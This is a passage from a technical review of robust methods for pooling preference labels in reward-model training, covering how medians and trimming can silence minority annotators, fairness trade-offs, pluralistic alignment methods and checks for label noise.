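Real judges' errors are correlated. The average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on HelpSteer2 and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. When correlated judges make only ordinary errors, averaging any number of them is no more precise than averaging $1/\gamma$ independent ones, where $\gamma$ is the correlation. That is about two judges for HelpSteer2 and 1.4 for UltraFeedback. Consistent with this, Acharya and colleagues found that adding a fourth judge hardly reduced the error. Judges with similar training may also fail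 on the same answers, in which case the percentages above understate how often two of three judges are bad.

Median-of-means can't help with a panel of three judges. If each judge is a separate block, it gives the ordinary median of their scores, and if all three share one block, it gives the mean.

The same arithmetic applies to people. If 30% of annotators hold a minority judgment and three annotators rate each answer, at least two of the three will hold that judgment for 22% of answers. On those answers, the geometric median moves towards the minority and limits the influence of any remaining annotator, who agrees with most of the population, as if that annotator were a faulty judge.

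## When robust pooling removes a minority, and how to keep it

Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators would gain 1 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 30 would lose 5. The mean gain is −0.8, so B is better on average. But two robust estimates favour A: the median and the 30% trimmed mean, which drops the 30 lowest and 30 highest values and averages the rest, are both +1.

If the 30 made a mistake and would really gain 1 like everyone else, +1 is the right estimate and the mean is badly wrong. If they meant it, the average person is 0.8 worse off with A, and the robust estimates have left 30 people out of the calculation.

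Perhaps only some of the 30 annotators meant their answers. The true average is 1 if none did and falls by 0.06 for each one who did, so B is better if at least 17 did. The median is +1 however many did. Repeat labels can help show how many meant their answers, as described earlier, but the median and the trimmed mean don't use that information.

### Choices have already lost the size of the loss

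This example assumes that someone has measured the gains and losses, but preference pairs record only choices. Under Bradley-Terry, an annotator who gains 1 from A chooses it 73% of the time, and one who loses 5 chooses it 0.7% of the time. Overall, A gets 51.4% of the labels, and the pooled fit estimates a reward difference of +0.06. If the 30 annotators in the minority lost 50 instead of 5, A would still get 51.2%, although the mean would fall to −14.3. The logistic curve is almost flat for losses this large, so a bigger loss hardly changes anyone's choices.

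The ordinary pooled fit therefore favours A too, but this error is small. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy would give A and B at odds of 1.7 to 1. Fitting with R3M's capped loss, with the cap of 0.3 used earlier, would give a reward difference of 0.92 and odds of about 10,000 to 1, so the policy would almost never give B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad the loss of information can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and let people choose by Bradley-Terry, with the utility difference multiplied by a constant $b$. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

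$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

however many people take part. For $b = 5$ this is about 2.5.

The 70/30 case comes close to this limit. If its utilities are divided by 5, the majority of 70 values A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the minority of 30 values A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving A produces an average utility of 0.14, and always giving B produces 0.30, which is 2.1 times as much. Vote counts would be enough to recover the average utility difference if the probability of choosing A rose linearly with that difference, but they aren't enough here because the logistic function is curved.

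Gölz and colleagues also found that the distortion of ordinary RLHF is at least about $b$ without a limit on KL divergence and can grow exponentially in $b$ with one. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a head-to-head vote, keeps the distortion near $b/2$. But this is only a worst-case guarantee, and with 51.4% of the votes for A, Nash learning would also choose A.

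### Opposite uses of a high loss

Trimming discards examples with high loss as bad data, but research on fairness often treats high loss as a sign of a neglected group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied systems such as speech recognizers, where people with an uncommon accent contribute little to the average loss. If training neglects them, some stop using the system, so the next round of data contains fewer of them and the system gets even worse for them.

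Their remedy is to minimize the worst average loss over all reweightings of the data within a certain distance of the original. In practice, they set a threshold, ignore every example whose loss is below it, and penalize the square of the excess for the rest. This is the opposite of trimming, which drops the examples with the highest losses.

If the smallest group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the data, allowing the reweighted data to be a distance of $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ from the original is enough to cover that group. This distance is 5.4 for a group of 30% and 9,801 for a group of 1%. Protecting very small groups therefore means allowing very large reweightings, which also lets a few bad examples dominate.

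Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this conflict. They write that an adversary can create a high-loss group that resembles a minority, and that nobody knows whether an algorithm can be both robust and fair to groups it can't identify.

They tested their method on text autocompletion. Crowdworkers retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English and rated the suggestions. Median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets, which were the minority, rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the other tweets. The experiment didn't use preference data or add any bad data, so it shows the benefit of protecting high-loss groups but doesn't test the harm of also protecting bad data that has high loss.

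In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) applied Shen and Sanghavi's iterative trimming to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend, after flipping some of the labels. They divided the examples into four sets by gender and outcome. In ordinary training, the smallest set had the highest loss at every stage, so trimming by loss would remove its members first. Trimming made the predictions more accurate but increased the gap between men and women on two measures of fairness.

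COMPAS isn't preference data either, and it records an outcome for each person that a label can get wrong. The mechanism is probably stronger with preferences, because a label expressing a minority judgment contradicts the pooled fit, so it has a high loss even when it is correct.

Roh and colleagues keep the trimming but limit how much of the remaining data can come from any one group, and adjust these limits during training. This stops the trimming from removing mainly one group's examples, but it requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

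### Medians among honest sources that differ

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) found that medians and trimmed means can fail even when every auditor is honest. In its experiments, 20 auditors check whether a language model treats two groups of people differently. Each auditor has a private set of test cases, such as a hospital's patient records, and shares only counts. Some auditors may work for the model's provider and report false counts to make the model look fair.

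The honest auditors' results differ widely because their test cases differ. As the researchers made the test sets less alike, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the auditors' estimates grew from 0.14 to 1.81. An outlier could therefore be a dishonest auditor or an honest hospital with unusual patients.

In one test, the rates at which the model labelled women and men as physicians differed by 15 percentage points, and the audit counted any gap of up to 5 points as fair. With no dishonest auditors, the median wrongly passed the model in 15% of runs and the trimmed mean in 20%. With 1 to 19 dishonest auditors, these error rates rose to 46% and 71%.

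Discarding outliers causes only part of this error. Like the median and the trimmed mean, a plain average of the auditors' rates counts every auditor equally, even though some have far more cases from one group than others, so it could also be biased. Still, the median's error was clearly larger when the test sets varied more. It stayed below 0.03 when the sets were nearly alike, but reached 0.26 with very different sets and only ten honest auditors.

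Biswas and colleagues propose comparing each auditor with that auditor's own past reports instead of with the other auditors. A new report that is $S$ standard deviations from what the auditor's history predicts gets a weight of $1/(1+S)^2$. An honest hospital with unusual patients keeps reporting similar numbers, while the simulated attackers keep changing theirs to cancel out the honest reports. With this defence, the physician model never passed the audit, even with 19 dishonest auditors.

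The study contains no preference data, but the principle resembles giving annotators the same pair twice. Both have the same weakness, since an attacker who tells the same lie every time looks consistent.

### Majority labels and hidden agreement

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) study what a majority vote discards. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and in 42.6% of these they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza et al. think annotators draw the line between the two in different places.

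HateXplain annotators also highlighted the words that led to their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. This is evidence that they judged the same words differently, although it can't rule out that someone chose the wrong label by accident.

They trained one model on the majority labels, another on the proportion of votes for each label, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, averaging those outputs at the end.

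| Training labels | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when they disagreed | Confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Vote shares | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| One output per annotator | 83% | 55% | 50% |

Accuracy here means matching the majority, so it can't show whether a model has kept the minority's view. On a 2–1 split, the three annotators match the majority only 67% of the time on average, which makes 58% less alarming. The last column is better evidence of harm. The model trained on majority labels was much more confident in its wrong answers, because those labels left out the disagreement between annotators. Muhumuza and colleagues used classification labels and describe the extension to reward models as a hypothesis.

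*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) is closer to preference data because its annotators judged answers from language models. Twenty Malaysians judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three answers per prompt and three people judging each. If the question was when Malaysia became independent, for example, one person might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most people accepted.

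That 79% is close to what chance would produce. People accepted 65% of all the answers. If each person had accepted each answer with a probability of 65%, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The study provides good evidence that people often accept several answers, but the 79% doesn't show that different cultural perspectives are the reason. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a reward model.

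### What robustness protects against

A few bad labels can reverse the result on a contested question. In the 70/30 case, A gets 51.4% of the labels. If three more people join and always choose B, A's share falls to 49.9% and the pooled fit reverses. B is the better answer here, but bad labels can also switch the fit from the better answer to the worse one.

Manipulation doesn't require recruiting anyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that exaggerating preferences also works against ordinary pooled RLHF. An annotator's effect on the pooled result depends on how far their rate of choosing A is from one half. Someone who would honestly choose A 55% of the time can have ten times as much effect by choosing it every time. If all 70 members of the majority always chose A, its share would rise from 51% to 70%.

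Carelessness does less harm because random clicks mostly cancel out, but it becomes a problem when a method learns from each person separately. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before building personal reward models for them. A personal model of someone who answered at random represents noise as that person's values.

Bad labels can also hurt minorities the most, because small groups have fewer good labels to offset them. Suppose ten people in a small group would each lose 5 from answer A, and two fake accounts join the group and each report a gain of 100. The group's mean becomes +12.5, which wrongly suggests that A benefits its members. The median is still −5, so using it protects the minority in this case.

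One way to detect bad labels is to compare them with a small set of trusted ones. *CleanRM* (2026) trains a reward model this way, without assuming that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong. Annotators mostly agree when an answer clearly fails to follow a simple instruction, but other pairs are much noisier. The hard part is deciding who provides the trusted labels, because if they all come from the majority, minority judgments will look like noise.

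### Robust estimates within groups, then an explicit rule across them

The fake-account example suggests using robust statistics to handle errors within each group, and deciding separately and openly how to combine the groups. Suppose the 70 and the 30 are two known groups, and an interface fault gives three people in each group an estimate of +50.

| Method | Estimate for A over B |
|---|---|
| Mean of everyone | +2.3 |
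| Median of everyone | +1 |
| Median of each group, combined 70 to 30 | −0.8 |

Only the last method recovers the correct average. The mean follows the fault, and the overall median ignores the smaller group.

Choosing how to weight the groups is a value judgement, and it can change the result. If the smaller group supplied 30% of the annotators but makes up 10% of the users, weighting by users gives +0.4, which favours A. Weighting the groups equally gives −2, which favours B. Using an overall median also involves such a choice, but the formula doesn't make it explicit.

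This approach has several drawbacks. Developers need to know who belongs to which group, which may be sensitive information, and the groups have to match the real differences of opinion. If a third of the smaller group likes A, the group's median won't reflect their view, just as the overall median didn't reflect the view of the 30. The approach also doesn't remove mistakes that a whole group shares, and neither does balancing blocks by group.

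*FGD-Align*, by Pan, Yu and colleagues, applies a related two-stage design to real preference data from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but its groups are criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, not groups of people. For each criterion, it converts each label to a number from 0.1 (B is clearly better) to 0.9 (A is clearly better) and finds a consensus with Tukey's biweight, a redescending method. It ranks annotators by how close they are to this consensus and uses the ranks to weight their labels. It then combines the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree, and trains a version of DPO on the result.

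With four annotators and the default settings, the one furthest from the consensus gets 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three find A slightly better (0.7) and one finds B clearly better (0.1), the plain average is 0.55 and the weighted average is about 0.65. The second stage can reduce a minority's influence further because it gives less weight to criteria that people dispute, which often include safety.

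On 200 MultiPref pairs with high agreement, FGD-Align reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for ordinary DPO. On 200 disputed pairs, its predictions were closer to 50–50 than DPO's and about as close as the untrained model's. Pan, Yu and colleagues conclude that FGD-Align preserves minority preferences better. But a model that always predicted 50–50 would get a perfect score on that test, even if it had learned nothing about the minority.

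### Maximizing the reward of the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group and then optimizes the policy for whichever group has the lowest reward. If B is worth 0 to everyone in the 70/30 case, the worst-off group gets −5 under A and 0 under B, so the method chooses B.

This conclusion depends on where each group's zero is set. Adding 10 to all the rewards of the 30 fits their labels equally well, because the labels depend only on differences in reward. The 30 would then get 5 under A and 10 under B, while the 70 still get 1 and 0. The 70 are now the worst-off group under either answer, so the method chooses A. The groups therefore need a common zero, which can be set, for example, by giving every group a reward of 0 for the reference model's typical answers.

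Small groups also have little data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, which is when the method is most needed. Their alternative uses everyone's labels to learn the traits that groups have in common, instead of training each group's reward model separately. It improved the win rate by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF on language tasks.

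Focusing on the worst-off group also makes manipulation easier. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. If an algorithm finds the groups by clustering the labels, a few people who coordinate extreme answers could form their own group, and the policy would then have to satisfy them before anyone else. A minimum group size would make this harder but would also exclude genuine groups below that size. Even with honest annotators, the rule would block a large gain for 99% of people to spare the worst-off 1% a tiny loss.

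### Keeping the spread of judgments until the answer is chosen

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, leave the language model as it is and change how the system picks an answer. The model writes several candidates, and several ratings $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of each give an estimate of how much people like it and how much they disagree. DARC then scores the candidate by

$$V = -\frac{1}{c}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-c\,r_i}\Big),$$

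where $c$ sets how cautious the system is. When $c$ is near zero, $V$ is the ordinary average. As $c$ grows, $V$ moves towards the lowest rating. With $c = 1$, answer A scores −3.8 in the 70/30 case, compared with 0 for B.

The choice of $c$ matters most in closer cases. If the 30 lost only 2 each, A's average would be +0.1. A would still narrowly beat B at $c = 0.1$, but at $c = 1$ its score would be −0.9. A developer can also limit the gap between the average and $V$, or choose the least divisive candidate among those with nearly the best scores.

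The last of these options did best when people rated the answers. One set of annotators' ratings determined the choice, and another set evaluated it. Compared with picking the candidate with the highest average, this option raised the mean score from 7.56 to 8.08 and reduced the standard deviation between annotators from 0.67 to 0.55. On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the mean rose from 7.62 to 8.34 and the standard deviation fell from 1.00 to 0.65. The mean may have risen because a divisive answer rated by only a few people can easily have the highest average by luck.

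Collecting several human ratings for every answer isn't practical in everyday use, so DARC can instead reword each answer slightly and measure how much a reward model's score changes. This change correlated with human disagreement at 0.41 after controlling for answer length and average reward. Zou and colleagues recommend using it to find prompts that people should check, not as an exact estimate of disagreement.

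DARC can only choose among the answers the model writes. If earlier training has made A 10,000 times as likely as B, B will almost never be among the candidates. DARC also favours answers that few people dislike, which may not include the one a minority wants.

$V$ is also very sensitive to false low ratings. If 99 people rate an answer 8 and one spammer rates it 0, the average falls to 7.9, but $V$ with $c = 1$ falls to 4.6. The next table compares the rules on the 70/30 case, before and after one of the 70 falsely reports a loss of 1,000. Positive values favour A.

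| Rule | Honest reports | One false report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.8 | −10.8 |
| Median | +1 | +1 |
| 30% trimmed mean | +1 | +0.85 |
| Group medians, combined 70 to 30 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Lowest group median | −5 | −5 |
| DARC's score with $c=1$ | −3.8 | −995 |

The group medians do well here partly because the example has two known groups, and members within each group agree. If reports were limited to a fixed scale, the false report would distort the mean and DARC much less.

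### A reward model for each person

If the groups are unknown, one can estimate a reward for each annotator instead. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) uses everyone's labels to train a small number of shared reward functions, and models each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. For a new annotator, only a few weights have to be estimated, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to do so.

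The language model then writes several answers, each personal reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. When opinions change, developers can recruit new annotators and estimate their weights without retraining the rest.

The voting rule can determine the result. Suppose 40 jurors rank three answers in the order A, C, B, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25 rank them C, B, A. A has the most first places and wins under plurality voting. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, whose supporters move to B, and B wins. But C beats both A and B in head-to-head votes, so it wins under Copeland's method, which counts such victories. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because language models often write several nearly identical answers, which don't split the vote under that rule. In her experiments, the choice of rule and the composition of the jury both had a large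 effect. However, the jurors were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

Ranking also discards the size of the loss. In the 70/30 case, A wins 70 to 30 under all of these rules. Averaging the personal rewards would favour B, but it requires everyone's rewards to be on the same scale. We can't distinguish a strong preference from an unusually careful annotator using comparisons alone, so finding out who has more at stake requires asking annotators another question, such as how much the difference matters to them.

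Voting limits manipulation because a spammer gets one vote, however extreme their labels are. But ten comparisons are too few to tell a spammer from someone with unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues list as an open question when personal rewards can be identified from sparse and conflicting comparisons. Personal models are therefore most convincing for annotators who have labelled many pairs and answered consistently when shown some of them again.

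## Checking a robust reward model before using it

A robust method returns a reward model whether it has removed annotators' errors or their opinions, so users need to check which it removed. The first checks below need only the data and some extra training runs. Later ones need annotator IDs, and the last requires going back to the annotators.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Judge the answers the model selects, as well as its accuracy | Accuracy holds up, but scores follow length more closely or the selected answers get no better |
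| 2. Train on data believed clean | The robust model does worse than the pooled fit |
| 3. Vary the assumed contamination rate | The best answer changes on more prompts than it does between two ordinary training runs |
| 4. Test on split pairs as well as unanimous ones | The model is much more certain than the annotators were divided |
| 5. Count whose labels lost weight | One group loses a much larger share than the others |
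| 6. Ask down-weighted annotators again | They repeat their choices as often as everyone else |

### More than pairwise accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured how much bad data this test can miss. Wu randomly swapped 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF and used the result to train two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Both were then tested on 8,552 untouched pairs.

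DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Its average margin shrank much faster. By Wu's fitted curve, swapping 16.3% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, and swapping 32.6% halved Gemma's.

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it mostly misses how random label flips shrink reward differences. Under Bradley-Terry, a 95–5 preference loses half its reward difference at a flip rate of 15%, and an 80–20 preference at 22%, so DeBERTa's result is about as expected. Gemma's is higher than this calculation can explain. Smaller reward differences aren't necessarily harmful, because halving all of them has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$, which a developer can undo by halving $\beta$. Large reward differences don't show that a model is sound either, since several of the bounded losses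 increase them without limit.

Changes in the ranking are more worrying. When trained with 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Two runs on the original labels would also disagree on some pairs, so this comparison needs a second such run as a baseline.

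The ordinary correlation between scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%, but it was 0.15 with 50%. Wu's headline figure of 0.39 for 50% swapped is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

Retained accuracy can make a reward model look more tolerant of label noise than it is. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels in four datasets and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30 to 40% of them were wrong. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. But guessing gives 50% accuracy, which is already 71% of a peak of 70%, so a model that kept 79% of such a peak would have lost most of what it had learned. Calibration can mislead too. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the gap between predicted probabilities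 and actual outcomes from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise pulled overconfident predictions towards 50%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 labels with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some of them with a level drawn at random. A random level reverses a preference three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. This lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7% on the RewardBench benchmark and from 65.4% to 62.9% on RM-Bench. These moderate losses seem to show even more tolerance of label noise, but the share of reversed labels is closer to Wu's 20 or 30% than to the 50% at which DeBERTa fell to chance.

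The averages also don't show the large differences between categories. On RewardBench, replacing half the labels lowered the score by 2 points on safety and 18 on reasoning. Replacing 25% lowered the overall RewardBench score by 4 points, so Afsharrad and colleagues' statement that performance at this level matches the clean baseline is true of RM-Bench but not of RewardBench.

A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much a language model improves when trained with it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used another reward model in place of the true reward, but the trends were similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

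This is partly because many ranking errors do no harm. Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt score 1.0 on average, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.6. The ranking is wrong, but training tends to make both answers rarer. Shang and colleagues therefore count an error only if the rejected answer scores above both the chosen answer and the policy's average. This count usually predicted the results better, though still weakly.

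A more direct test is to use the reward model to select answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, took the answer that each reward model scored highest, and rescored these answers with the model trained on the original labels. Selecting with that same model raised the average score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained on 50% swapped labels gained nothing, as expected, because those labels contain no information. Yet every model's own scores for its selected answers rose when there were more answers to select from, so the selected answers need to be scored independently, ideally by people who include some of the dissenters.

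### The cost on clean data

Like trimming, other robust methods can lose accuracy when no labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons with known reward weights and no flipped labels, and measured the distance between the estimated and true weights as a share of the true weights' size. The error was 0.16 for DPO, 0.31 for a likelihood with a built-in flip rate, 0.45 for rDPO and 0.18 for their own method, RW-DPO. RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight between 1 (trust the label) and 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only where the model's prediction contradicts the label.

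On a language model, however, label-correcting methods did better than plain DPO even without added flips. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 unaltered UltraFeedback comparisons. A judge preferred RW-DPO's answers to plain DPO's 52.8% of the time, and PLC-DPO's answers to plain DPO's 53.8% of the time. A dataset with no added flips can still contain errors, and UltraFeedback may contain enough of them for correction to help. Alternatively, the methods may help for some reason unrelated to errors.

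It also helps to count how many correct labels a method wrongly flags. In simulations where only clear-cut comparisons were flipped, RW-DPO flagged 0.8% of the correct labels, PLC-DPO flagged 15%, and a method that shifts labels much as R3M does flagged 35%. A low rate in simulation doesn't guarantee a low rate on a language model. On the language model, with random flips, RW-DPO flagged 11 to 13% of the correct labels and caught only about 30% of the flipped ones.

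The trusted set should include close pairs that many people have labelled, because much of the distortion happens on close calls. A set of unanimous, obvious pairs would make this check too easy. If careful annotators split 60–40 on a pair, the right reward difference is 0.4, but R3M with a cap of 0.3 returns 1.4. Both values favour the same response, so accuracy is the same. The check should therefore compare the size of the reward differences as well as their direction.

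### Which answers change places

Nobody knows the true contamination rate, so a result that depends on the assumed rate reflects that assumption. In the 70/30 example from the previous section, where 70 people gain 1 from answer A and 30 lose 5, a trimmed mean favours B if it drops less than 20% of the values from each end and A if it drops more.

One can check a reward model by training it at several assumed rates, say 0, 5, 10 and 20%, having each version rank the same answers to a few hundred prompts, and counting the prompts on which the top answer changes. Two runs at the same rate with different random seeds provide the baseline. If the top answer changes on 9% of prompts between rates and on 8% between seeds, the assumed rate hardly matters. If the changes are concentrated on one topic, such as refusals, someone should read them even when the total is small.

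Very small changes to the data can reorder a Bradley-Terry ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote on a language model leaderboard affected the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the ranking to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of answers, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model. On MT-bench, which used expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

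In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A trimmed loss drops such votes first, so even a tiny trimming share could have determined which model came first on the leaderboard. A judge model rated both votes as atypical, but an atypical vote can be sincere. A leaderboard also fits only one number per language model, and its top two can be nearly tied, so these percentages don't apply directly to reward models.

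### Split pairs, scored label by label

On a test set labelled by majority vote, reward models score higher when they agree with the majority, so a method that has discarded a minority judgment can look like an improvement. Testing only on unanimous pairs has a similar problem, because it leaves out the pairs on which the minority disagreed.

Keeping the individual labels makes a better test possible. Suppose annotators split 70–30 on a pair. A model that gives A a probability of 70% and one that gives it 99% have the same accuracy, but their average losses, $-\log$ of the probability given to each annotator's choice, are very different:

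| Predicted probability of A | Average loss on a 70–30 split |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 99% | 1.39 |

This score also penalizes a model that always predicts 50–50, which can do well on some measures of minority preservation. Evaluators should report it separately for unanimous and split pairs, since a robust model can improve on the first while getting worse on the second. If the loss on split pairs rises, rescaling the rewards may lower it. If it stays high at every scale, the model has probably learned the wrong ranking for some of those pairs.

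A good score still doesn't mean that the policy will serve the 30%, because optimization can turn a 70–30 prediction into near-certainty. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark for individual preferences and reports that its scores correlate much better than those of other benchmarks with the quality of the answers a reward model selects or trains a policy to give. The benchmark is a useful addition when the aim is to serve individuals.

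### Who lost their labels

Suppose 80 annotators from one group and 20 from another give 100 labels each, and a robust method drops 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, or 10%. If 480 of the dropped labels come from the larger group and 520 from the smaller one, the method has removed 6% of the larger group's labels and 26% of the smaller group's. For methods that lower weights instead of dropping labels, one can add up the lost weight in each group.

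Chance can produce some of this gap, especially if a few people account for most of the dropped labels. If a method removed ten of the 100 annotators at random, there would be about a 2.5% chance that at least five of them came from the group of 20. Such a result is suspicious in a single comparison, but not if someone has compared ten groupings.

Tests of spam filters provide evidence that methods of this kind remove the wrong people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) scored annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest scorers from two datasets that still contained known spammers. In one dataset, 123 people rated the safety of conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers. On the safety data, two of the methods worked best when they removed only 2 to 4% of annotators,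 far fewer than the 15% who were spammers. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than leaving everyone in. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label away from that of the genuine annotators.

Most spammers' labels were indistinguishable from those of honest annotators. The spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas the methods were much better at finding people who answered at random. In preference data with the answers in random order, someone who always clicks the left one looks random, so agreement scores should find them. But someone who always picks the longer answer without reading will score well if the majority also prefers long answers.

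Fleisig and colleagues don't report removal rates by demographic group. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) suggests discarding weighted portions of data from each group so that no group is removed entirely. This prevents the worst imbalance, but equal removal rates would also be wrong if one group was recruited through an agency with more spammers.

Demographic groups may also be the wrong ones to compare. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that men and women who annotated a sentiment dataset did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with the combined labels, and neither did conservatives, moderates and liberals. It therefore makes sense to also group annotators by their choices, such as how often they prefer the shorter answer, and compare removal rates between those groups.

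### Asking again

When there is a gap in removal rates, one can test whether the down-weighted annotators were careless by applying the consistency checks described earlier to a sample of them and to a random sample of the other annotators. With 30 people in each sample and 20 repeated pairs per person, the difference between the two average consistency rates has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, assuming that individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 points.

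If the down-weighted annotators repeat 91% of their choices when shown the same comparisons again, and the others repeat 93%, the method has mostly been down-weighting dissent. If the down-weighted annotators repeat only 55%, it has mostly been down-weighting noise. Individual rates matter too, because an average of 74% could come from half of the down-weighted annotators being careless and half being firm dissenters.

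Repeating only the labels that the model contradicted can spoil the comparison, because these include a disproportionate number of slips. If a careful annotator shares the majority's tastes but clicks the wrong button on 5% of pairs, all of that person's contradicted labels may be slips, and on a second try they would reverse about 95% of them. Drawing pairs at random from everything each person labelled, by the same rule in both samples, avoids this problem.

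Annotators should also choose again without seeing their earlier choices. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to pick the better of two answers on 20 pairs. On four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice. They did not point out the switch in 91% of cases, and in 21% of cases their explanation matched the answer they had rejected. An annotator who confirms a recorded label may therefore just be accepting what is on the screen.

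Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future work, and there seems to be no published comparison of this kind for a robust reward model. Such a comparison may be impossible for old public datasets because nobody can contact the annotators.

### Why random flips are a weak test

Most of the tests described so far flip labels at random, as does the benchmark in *PLC-DPO*. Random flips tend to cancel out among similar pairs, but clustered errors don't, because the pairs that could correct them are wrong in the same way. For random flips, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) proves that if the data are sufficiently concentrated and well separated, the risk of error stays close to zero until the flip rate nears one half.

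In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured the angle between the estimated and true reward weights, which indicates whether a method has learned what people care about, regardless of the overall size of the rewards. With random flips, the angle was 22 degrees for DPO and 21 to 22 degrees for every robust method, so almost all the benefit of robustness came from restoring the size of the rewards. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the angle was 34 degrees for DPO and 32 to 34 degrees for the robust methods. Training on the correct labels gave 9 degrees in both cases, so no method came close to repairing clustered errors.

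Some benchmarks flip labels in a more structured way. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also flips pairs according to length, to create a bias towards short answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes errors more likely on close comparisons and calls this more realistic. In Wu's experiment, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact. This is surprising because labels on close calls should carry little information. It also contrasts with Bukharin and colleagues' robot experiments, where reversing the most obvious comparisons was ruinous. Both results still suggest that the location of the errors can matter as much as their number.

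Even when a test flips labels in a structured way, it treats the original labels as correct, and a method scores well by restoring them. If the "flipped" labels came from annotators who prefer short answers, restoring the majority's choice would be a mistake because it would discard a real preference.

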